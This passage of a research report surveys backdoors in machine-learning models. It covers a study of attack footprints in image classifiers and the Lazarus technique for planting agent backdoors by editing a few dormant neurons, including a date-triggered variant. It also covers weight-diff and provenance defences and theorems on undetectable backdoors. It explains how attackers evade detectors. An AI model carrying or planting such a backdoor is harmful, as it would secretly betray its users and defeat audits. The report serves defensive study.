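An attacker could also leave the activations alone and choose a trigger unlike anything in the defender's pool. The Harry Potter backdoor is exposed because people ask about Harry Potter for ordinary reasons. A memorised string of arbitrary characters has no related topics, so a defender can't approach it gradually by testing similar prompts.

Two of the eight backdoored models had triggers of this kind, each a fixed string that makes the model comply with any harmful request. The method recovered neither string. The top groups were instead requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, with z mostly between 4 and 6. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the anchor had received separate safety training, and models with separate safety training normally differ in how they handle harmful requests. The researchers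 think the effect is too concentrated to be an ordinary difference, though they have no formal test for this.

That clue came from the payload, not the trigger. A model that repeats the user's wrong suggestions after "Quartz ledger:" might provide no clue from either, since the trigger words are arbitrary and the payload affects no particular topic. This is less of a problem when the hidden behaviour appears without the trigger. One model in the study deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out with a z of 12.7, so the auditor didn't need the password.

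Arbitrary triggers do produce a large signal once they appear. The two memorised strings had z values of about 65 and 95 on the cosine score. A defender could in principle run both the suspect and the reference model on every incoming prompt, for roughly twice the computation, and stop the suspect before it answered if the score was very large. Before release, the defender would need another source of candidate strings. The Microsoft scanner could extract some from the suspect, and the defender could rank them by how much the two models disagreed, but only if the suspect had memorised its trigger well enough to leak it.

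## Does a backdoor hidden in one place show up in another?

A backdoor that one detector misses may leave clear evidence for another. To see how often this happens, Tajalli and colleagues used ten published attacks to plant backdoors in image classifiers. Their October 2026 study measured the traces each one left in three places: input space (how much the trigger changes the picture), feature space (how far apart the activations for triggered and clean pictures are) and parameter space (whether a few parts of the network carry the backdoor).

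The ten attacks work in different ways. BadNets adds a small patch to the picture, and Blend mixes in a faint second image. WaNet warps the picture slightly and BppAttack coarsens its colours, changes a person would hardly notice. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are adaptive attacks on detectors that rely on latent separability, the tendency of triggered and clean activations to form separate groups. They weaken the association between the trigger and the attacker's label, so that the two groups overlap more. Narcissus and Grond keep the correct labels on their poisoned pictures, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. DFST uses a change of visual style as its trigger. DFBA alters a trained network directly, without poisoned data.

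Most of the analysis uses ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on four sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. The team ran nine of the attacks twice on each dataset, once with more of the pictures poisoned (usually 5%) and once with fewer (usually 0.3%). DFBA poisons no pictures, so it ran once per dataset, bringing the total to 76 configurations (9 × 4 × 2 + 4).

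### One measure from each space

The study uses 16 metrics, ten of them for input space. One of the simplest adds up the changes to all the colour values in a picture:

ℓ₁ = Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is a colour value in the clean picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x′ᵢ is the same value with the trigger present. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If a patch changes 27 of them by 0.8, ℓ₁ is 21.6. If a faint pattern changes all of them by 0.05, ℓ₁ is about 154, so the patch looks quieter. But a metric that records only the largest single change gives 0.8 for the patch and 0.05 for the pattern, which makes the patch look louder. The same reversal occurred with real attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets had an ℓ₁ of 13.2 and Blend had 230, while their largest changes were 0.81 and 0.19.

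Whether a defender finds a backdoor can also depend on when they look. Adap-Patch uses a fainter trigger in the training pictures (ℓ₁ = 22.5 on CIFAR-10) than in the pictures it later uses to attack the trained model (74.1). A search of the training data therefore gives the defender less evidence than a check of incoming pictures.

For feature space, the silhouette score measures how cleanly poisoned and clean pictures split into two groups. For a single picture it is

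s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the picture's average distance from the rest of its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. A picture with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and one with a = b = 5 scores 0. The model's score is the average over all the pictures. At the 0.3% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.36 and Adap-Patch scored 0.05.

The silhouette score is harder to interpret when the poisoned pictures don't form a single group. WaNet's poisoned pictures split into subgroups according to what they originally showed, and this scatter affects the score whether or not each subgroup overlaps with clean pictures. Tajalli and colleagues therefore introduced another metric, CDBI, which compares each subgroup separately with clean pictures of the attacker's target class. For one subgroup it is

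(S_clean + S_poisoned) / M,

where each S is the average distance of a group's pictures from their centre and M is the distance between the two centres. If both groups have a spread of 2, the value is 0.5 when the centres are 8 apart and 4 when they are 1 apart, so a high value means a small footprint. The team calculated both metrics on a two-dimensional map of the activations, which does not preserve distances. CDBI's ranking of the attacks on this map agreed only moderately with its ranking on the raw activations, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.84 depending on the dataset.

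Parameter space requires a look at the parts of the network. ResNet18 applies many filters to a picture, and each filter produces an output called a channel. TUP, the study's other new metric, looks for channels that respond strongly to the trigger and also have a strong influence on later layers. For channel j it is

TUPⱼ = (Tⱼ / T′ⱼ) × Uⱼ.

Tⱼ, called TAC, is the average change in the channel's output when the trigger appears. T′ⱼ is the same quantity in a clean network trained on the same data. Dividing Tⱼ by T′ⱼ removes the change that any network would show because the picture is different. Uⱼ, called UCLC, is an upper limit on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. If the trigger changes a channel's output by 12 in the backdoored network and by 3 in the clean one, and Uⱼ is 5, then TUP is (12 / 3) × 5 = 20.

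The study reports the average TUP over the network's last convolutional layer, which can hide a backdoor concentrated in a few channels. If 511 channels score 1 and one scores 100, the average is 1.19. DFBA puts its backdoor in one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, its largest trigger response was 413, while no other attack exceeded 14.3. Yet its average TUP was 10.2, lower than the 16.2 and 23.1 of BadNets.

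### No attack was quietest everywhere

The table gives each attack's average footprint in each space. For every dataset, the researchers placed the configurations on a scale from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest), then averaged each attack's positions.

| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
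| WaNet | Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Coarser colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space, and Grond in parameter space. Grond was the most balanced across the three, but even it scored 0.42 in input space. DFST left large footprints in both input and feature space, so an attack that is conspicuous in input space is not necessarily hidden in feature space.

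The researchers also checked whether different metrics rank the attacks in the same order. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of metrics within each dataset and averaged the results. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was −0.09 between input and feature metrics, −0.28 between input and parameter metrics and +0.42 between feature and parameter metrics. Metrics from the same space ranked the attacks more similarly, with averages of 0.69 for input, 0.61 for feature and 0.50 for parameter.

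Finding few traces of a backdoor in the picture is almost no help in predicting whether it leaves few in the activations. Few traces in the activations are a better predictor of few traces in the weights, though partly because failed backdoors tend to leave few in both.

The negative correlation between input and parameter space is less certain. The 76 configurations come from only ten attacks, and configurations of the same attack resemble each other. When the team resampled whole attacks to allow for this, the 95% interval for the correlation across the pooled datasets ran from −0.41 to 0.07. A more robust result was that correlations within a space exceeded correlations across spaces by 0.50 on average, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

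Averaging over pairs of individual metrics may understate the pattern, because single metrics are noisy. Ranking the ten attacks by the figures in the table gives a correlation of about −0.75 between the input and parameter columns. But this may reflect the attacks' design goals. WaNet and BppAttack were designed to make triggers invisible, while Grond was designed to keep the backdoor from depending on a few sensitive channels. Showing that a fainter trigger causes a larger internal footprint would require varying the trigger's visibility in one attack while keeping everything else the same.

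### Backdoors that look quiet because they failed

A network that never learned the backdoor also shows few traces of it, because the trigger has little effect on the network. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch succeeded on 92.2% of triggered pictures in CIFAR-10 but on only 2.98% in CIFAR-100, yet the silhouette scores were almost identical, at 0.050 and 0.058. Distinguishing a working, well-hidden backdoor from one that barely exists therefore requires the attack success rate as well as the silhouette score.

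BppAttack on Imagenette is a more extreme case. At the lower poisoning rate, the attack worked on only 1.02% of triggered pictures, and its largest trigger response was 0.39, the smallest such value in the study. At the higher rate, it worked on 73.6%, and the response rose to 59.2. Retraining the same attack can also change the results. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two weakest backdoors had noticeably lower TUP.

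To check whether failed backdoors explained the results, Tajalli and colleagues repeated their rankings without the weaker ones. Requiring a success rate of at least 60% left 61 configurations, and requiring 80% left 51. The attack that left the least trace in each space stayed the same. But at 80%, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one configuration left, so the team trained each of those configurations another 14 times. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached 80%.

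Adap-Patch's silhouette scores stayed low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 models backdoored with four other attacks was 0.37. But its values overlapped with those of the other attacks on a metric that compares the distributions of clean and triggered activations, so it was not hidden on every measure of activations.

The trade-off between stealth and success rate also varied by space. There was almost none in input space, where BppAttack and DFBA combined the smallest footprints with success rates close to 100%. In the other two spaces, the backdoors with the smallest footprints were weaker. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest footprint in feature space, with a success rate of 41.6%. Grond on CIFAR-10 had the two smallest in parameter space, with success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%.

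A network with a low score can still look abnormal. The clean CIFAR-10 network had a UCLC of 6.1, while Grond's networks had 3.6 and 3.2. The study counts a lower value as a smaller footprint, but a defender who knew the normal value might find Grond's suspicious. STRIP's adaptive attacker left similar evidence by making the labels of blended clean images almost random. But on Tiny-ImageNet, Grond's UCLC was 4.3, close to the clean network's 4.2. UCLC also varied by about 17% between training runs of the same attack.

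### Whether defences can use the footprints

Most of these metrics require the trigger or the poisoned images, which a defender rarely has. A defender could calculate only UCLC from the weights alone. The researchers therefore tested whether the footprints were useful in practice by running ten existing defences against the attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three of the defences are designed to reconstruct the trigger, four to detect poisoned or triggered images (including spectral signatures and STRIP), and three to repair the network.

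For each defence, the team tested whether attacks with smaller footprints were better at evading it. A weak backdoor might seem to evade detection, or to be easy to repair, only because it was weak, so the team removed the differences that the dataset and the original success rate could explain before measuring the correlation.

Metrics were most strongly associated with a defence's results when both dealt with the same kind of evidence. Input metrics were most closely associated with the results of input-based defences, feature metrics with those of detectors that examine activations, and parameter metrics with those of methods that prune or repair the network. No metric predicted evasion of every defence. Evading five detectors is therefore weaker evidence of stealth if all five examine activations, because a sixth that examines the weights might catch the attack.

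### From image classifiers to language models

The rankings change even between kinds of image network. Tajalli and colleagues compared feature-space rankings using Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between orders, which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.73 between two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, but only 0.35 between ResNet18 and ViT-Small, which is a transformer, like most language models. Some of the disagreement arose because attacks failed on the transformer. WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.5% to 22.1%, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. The team could not calculate the parameter metrics for the transformer because those metrics apply only to convolutional channels.

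An attacker can hide a trigger in an image by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so a trigger hidden in text has to be something that would normally appear there, such as a topic or a style. Input metrics such as ℓ₁ therefore have no close equivalent for text. The study also didn't measure outputs, and a language model's reply contains much more evidence than a classifier's label.

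The numbers therefore don't carry over to language models, but the general pattern has appeared there too. ConfGuard caught most of the style triggers that ONION missed, and functional attribution caught the Gemma backdoor that evaded a Mahalanobis detector. A full equivalent of the image study for language models would need new weight metrics for attention heads and MLP neurons, and would have to cover outputs as well.

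None of the ten attacks left the fewest traces in every place, but this doesn't prove that such an attack is impossible. The researchers warn that an attacker could optimise against any fixed set of metrics, which is one reason they recommend reporting several kinds of footprint instead of a single stealth score.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

DFBA shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by altering it after training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that small changes to a language model's weights can also plant one in an AI agent, a system that runs commands and uses other software on someone's behalf. The researchers, all at Microsoft, call their method Lazarus.

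A neuron in a language model is a small unit inside an MLP block, with its own weights. Some neurons are dormant, meaning they are rarely active and removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues made a model write an attacker's command when a trigger appeared by altering fewer than ten dormant neurons. The altered neurons remained largely inactive on ordinary text.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports how often three backdoored open-weight models wrote a harmless test command. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers altered seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. On recorded test sessions, the model wrote the command at least 98.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it. When the model generated text freely, one setup produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. For the larger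 Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the setup. These rates don't measure how often a complete attack would succeed.

Ordinary tests may easily miss a backdoor like this. The altered Qwen models kept most of their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Their pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of agent tasks, fell from 46.59% (41 of 88) to 42.05% (37 of 88), a difference small enough to be chance. A defender without the original model's score wouldn't notice the drop. Predictions on ordinary text also changed very little. In the published results for Nemotron and Qwen, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' predictions was at most 0.018.

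The trigger can be a condition that a test would never contain. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the date reaches 2027. A tester who ran the agent throughout 2026 with the correct date would never see the payload, and the attacker wouldn't have to supply the trigger.

Several of the detectors described earlier would also have less evidence. An attacker who edits the weights doesn't need to poison the training data, so activation clustering and spectral signatures would find no poisoned examples there. The Microsoft scanner would probably have no memorised examples to extract either. The activations do change sharply when the trigger appears, so a detector running alongside the agent might still detect the backdoor. ConfGuard might also detect the fixed command, although a very short command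 could end before ConfGuard had counted enough confident tokens.

The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could be an insider, someone with a stolen account or access to the system that builds the model, or someone who publishes a modified copy on a public hub. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

### Comparing the weights with the original

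A defender who has the original weights can find the alteration by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights. If the two models should be identical, any nonzero difference marks a weight that has changed. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* notes that this comparison can reveal even the tiniest alterations. The defender needs neither the trigger nor any knowledge of the payload. Altering so few neurons leaves the model's ordinary behaviour nearly intact, but it also means the defender has very few neurons to inspect.

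Many models that people download differ from the original even when nobody has tampered with them, because their publishers have fine-tuned them or compressed them to run on smaller machines. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's advice to compare every saved copy of a model with its declared base, both before first use and whenever it changes. Legitimate fine-tuning spreads its changes across much of the model, whereas a backdoor of this kind usually makes large changes to the weights of a few neurons.

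Suppose a model has 36 layers with 12,000 neurons each, and fine-tuning moves every neuron's list of weights by 1% of its length. An attacker then moves seven of the lists by 100% of their length. If every list has length 1, the overall size of the change is

√(432,000 × 0.01² + 7 × 1²) ≈ 7.1,

compared with about 6.6 for fine-tuning alone. An increase of 8% in the total would attract no attention. But the seven altered lists each moved 100 times as far as any other, so a defender who ranks the neurons one by one finds them at once. Real fine-tuning is less even than this, and some neurons move much further than others for harmless reasons.

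This comparison of weights works best when the backdoor is concentrated in a small part of the model. Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data also changes weights throughout the model. Khilar had to compare such a model with several clean fine-tuned ones to pick out part of the trigger. An attacker could also try to spread the backdoor over many neurons. Grond does something similar in image classifiers by discouraging overly sensitive channels, though it lost some reliability. Spreading the change would make it harder to distinguish from fine-tuning, but an exact comparison would still show that the two files differ.

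Users of public model hubs often want a model that differs from the original. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a large model hub, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell if someone had also slipped in a backdoor. Comparing the model with its original would confirm that the weights had changed, which the user already knew. The user would still have to work out which changes removed the refusals and which, if any, did something else.

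### When no trusted original exists

A defender may have no original model to compare against, either because the developer never released it or because the publisher doesn't say which model they started from. A dishonest publisher could also name the wrong base model. The comparison would then show large differences everywhere, making a few altered neurons much harder to find.

Without a reference, the defender has to look for weights that are unusual in themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents built on the most capable AI models can identify such anomalous edits. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that an AI agent had built. It flagged 91.4% of the altered test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

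That false positive rate is a serious problem if backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 downloaded models contained this kind of backdoor, the detector would flag about nine of them along with about 96 clean models, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. The detector could still help an auditor choose which models to examine first, but a model it clears is not necessarily safe. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told readers that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

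A defender could also build a substitute for the original, as activation-matched finetuning does. But that method requires a clean anchor, and it compares activations rather than identifying altered weights.

Microsoft's researchers therefore strongly emphasize provenance, a record of where a model came from and who has changed it since. The company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) had already called for protecting a model's integrity from development through deployment. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs show a model's provenance, and whether anyone has audited it, before users can download it. They also warn buyers that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety.

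Provenance can show that nobody altered a model after a particular point, but not that the model was clean at that point. An official copy of Gaperon matches its published original exactly and contains both Latin triggers. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data, an official copy would likewise match the original and contain the backdoor. If an insider changed the weights before the developer recorded the official version, later comparisons with that version wouldn't reveal the change. Microsoft's guidance therefore covers models a company builds itself as well as those it downloads. Copies saved earlier in training could serve as references if the company keeps them somewhere the insider can't reach.

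Even if tests can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, a defender can limit the harm one could do. A short command can download and run a program of any length, so the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do rather than how many neurons the attacker changed. Microsoft advises companies to give agents only the access they need, run their code in isolation, restrict their network connections and require a person to approve high-impact actions.

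## Can backdoor detection ever be guaranteed?

Papailiopoulos's remark that no scan can prove a model safe was practical advice, but computer scientists have also proved theorems about whether backdoors can be detected. Some of these theorems favour the attacker and others the defender, but they conflict less than they seem to because their assumptions differ about what the attacker controls and what the defender can see and compute.

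### Backdoors that work like signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it.

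They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's model from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It fails to distinguish the models if its advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n as n grows.

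A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a black-box defender cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even a white-box defender cannot. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that a white-box defender has the training data as well as every weight.

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the published key, but producing a valid one without the private key is infeasible. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the attacker builds this check into the model, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. The model gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and otherwise answers exactly as the original model would.

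If unforgeable digital signatures exist, every training procedure provably has a black-box undetectable backdoor that is triggered by a valid signature in the input. The clean and backdoored models can differ only on inputs that contain such a signature, so a defender who found a difference would have forged one. The assumption is mild because, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

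Unlike with many of the triggers described earlier, an almost correct signature doesn't help a defender, because changing a single character normally makes a signature invalid. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help a defender construct a new one either.

The guarantee covers only detection by querying the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, and they say that such a person may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. That person still couldn't find an input that activates it. The trigger may also be noticeable when it is used, because a signature in a text prompt could look like a long run of random characters. A perplexity check might flag it at that point, even though no amount of earlier testing would have revealed the backdoor.

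### When the defender has every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. For an input x, the network computes

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. An honest trainer draws each list gᵢ from a normal distribution and each shift bᵢ at random, then trains only the weights wᵢ.

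The attacker draws the lists gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which the product ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ with a secret list ω is always very close to a number halfway between two integers, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding ω to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the cosine is cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81. If ⟨g, ω⟩ is 3.5, adding ω changes the cosine to cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81. Reversing every term also reverses the model's answer, unless the input was extremely close to the boundary between the two answers.

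The attacker's lists lie in thin layers spaced evenly along the direction ω, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". A defender who doesn't know ω has to find it among a vast number of other directions. Bruna, Regev and colleagues had already shown that finding it efficiently would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to decide whether the shortest step between two points of a lattice is below a given length or far above it. The other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions.

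The theorem proves that the backdoor is white-box undetectable, assuming that at least one of these two problems is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm. If a defender had an efficient test for backdoored models, anyone given lists from an unknown source could train a network on them and use the test to tell whether the lists were normal or pancakes, which would contradict the assumption. The spectral method from the earlier section on activations must therefore fail here too, unless it can solve a lattice problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

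Because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, a customer could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. This works if the company provides only computing power, but not if the customer also depends on the company to design the training.

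Anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker's change can subtract one from the other to get ω, and can then activate the backdoor on any input. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

The proof also does not extend to the models discussed in the rest of this report. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on a different hard problem, and describe their work as a proof of concept. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), they left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general, and some later constructions have evaded only selected defences,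 with no proof that they would evade others.

Undetectability here also means that a model looks honestly trained, not that it matches a particular original, so comparing its weights with those of a clean copy could still expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through ordinary data poisoning are probably detectable, citing the success of spectral methods.

### Do the lattice results of November 2026 matter?

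In November 2026, Anthropic released new results on lattice cryptography, including a quantum attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, describes its target as module lattices. These have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptographic systems more efficient. For a module lattice built from k components of size n, the attack's running time is roughly

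n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k.

A fast algorithm for module lattices doesn't refute the assumption behind the white-box theorem, because that assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, most of which lack module structure. The title of Anthropic's paper, as given in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), also mentions "integral lattices", but Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that other results in the release strengthen the theoretical basis for such systems. If anything, this supports the assumption and makes it slightly more likely that undetectable backdoors of this kind exist.

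The running time isn't polynomial either. For n = 1,024, n³ is about 10⁹, while n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only when the components are extremely large. The US standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024.

The signature backdoor is safer still because it needs only one secure signature scheme of any kind. An attacker might choose ML-DSA, a US standard based on module lattices. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-DSA.

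OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect the undetectability theorems either. The hypothesis implied that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case, and OpenAI's algorithm solves them in subexponential time. That can still be far longer than polynomial time, and the theorems rule out only polynomial-time detectors. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

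### Why a detector has to assume something

A defender with unlimited time could find ω by trying every possibility. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on detection that holds regardless of computing power.

In their model, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. An attacker replaces each example with probability γ, drawing the replacement from another distribution, P_b. The detector has to decide whether this happened, with an error probability of at most α for any P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, for some small β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, so the two must be very different.

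The theorem covers a detector with much more information than most auditors have, namely the whole training set and exact knowledge of P₀. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, the detector's guaranteed error is no better than 1/2, the same as guessing. If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, the size N of the training set must satisfy

N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/2α)).

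An auditor who has only the finished model and some clean examples can do no better at detecting backdoors than one who has the training set, because the one with the training set could train the model and run the same test.

In the proof, the attacker draws every poisoned example from a secret list. Suppose there are 10¹² possible examples, all equally likely in clean data, and the list is 10⁹ of them chosen at random. In a training set of 1,000 examples, 5% poisoning means about 50 poisoned examples. A detector that knew the list would expect about one listed example in a clean set of that size, so it would notice 51. Without the list, it would see 1,000 examples scattered at random, just as in clean data. Only repeated examples could expose the attacker, and the chance of a repeat among the 50 is about one in a million.

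The formula implies that a detector for CIFAR-10 with a guaranteed error of at most 10% would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images when β is 0.001. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it would need about 60 examples.

Meeting this minimum is no guarantee of success. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a suitable detector exists if

α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²).

If there are only ten possible examples and half the data is poisoned, about 1,060 training examples are enough for an error of 10%. For Iris, the same formula gives about 4 × 10¹³ examples, even if every example were poisoned. So even for this small dataset, the theorems show only that the number needed is between 60 and 4 × 10¹³.

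The CIFAR-10 figure is also less alarming than it looks. A universal detector has to work for every possible kind of clean data, and the clean data in the proof is random noise, with all images equally likely. Real photographs are far more predictable, and a detector can use that predictability. The definition also doesn't require the poisoned data to plant a working backdoor, which a real attacker needs and which often leaves evidence.

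A smaller example from the same paper is closer to a real attack. The detector projects every training example onto a chosen line and tests whether the projections have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line flips some labels and moves those examples so that their projections keep the same distribution. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise suspicion, although the poison had shifted the classifier's decision boundary. A test along another line could have caught the poison, just as other detectors caught Keenan and colleagues' obfuscated backdoor.

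Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack. They prove that if those assumptions are narrow enough for an algorithm to learn what unusual data looks like, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attacker's distribution. The successful detectors described earlier all make such assumptions. For example, ConfGuard assumes the payload is a fixed text, and BEAT assumes the payload disables refusals.

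### A game with the trigger in hand

The defender's position improves if the task is to check one particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger, x*.
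3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to determine which.

Both functions must belong to a class the defender knows, such as all decision trees below a certain size. The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives.

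The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose the functions in a class each return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could pick the trigger first, f could return 1 on the trigger and f* could return 1 somewhere else. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one special input, along with a different input on which it returns 0, and could only guess which function it had. Because the trigger is random in the real game, the attacker needs a method that works for almost any trigger.

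How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the class contains all rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise". Any single number can get either label, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0, so d = 1.

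With unlimited computing, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects much less than 1/d of inputs, and the guarantee weakens as that share approaches 1/d.

To win, the defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any on which f* differs from f, so most of the new functions don't learn the backdoor. With d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁵, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins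 at least 99.8% of the time. Activation-matched finetuning is similar in that its reference model doesn't learn the backdoor either.

If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, then change the label of one. The other labels give no information about what the changed label should have been.

For neural networks, d typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With 8 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one ordinary input in 8 billion. A backdoor triggered by a long random phrase might qualify, but one triggered by a topic such as Harry Potter would not.

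### What is possible and what is efficient

The learning algorithm behind this guarantee takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also find that defence can be easier than learning.

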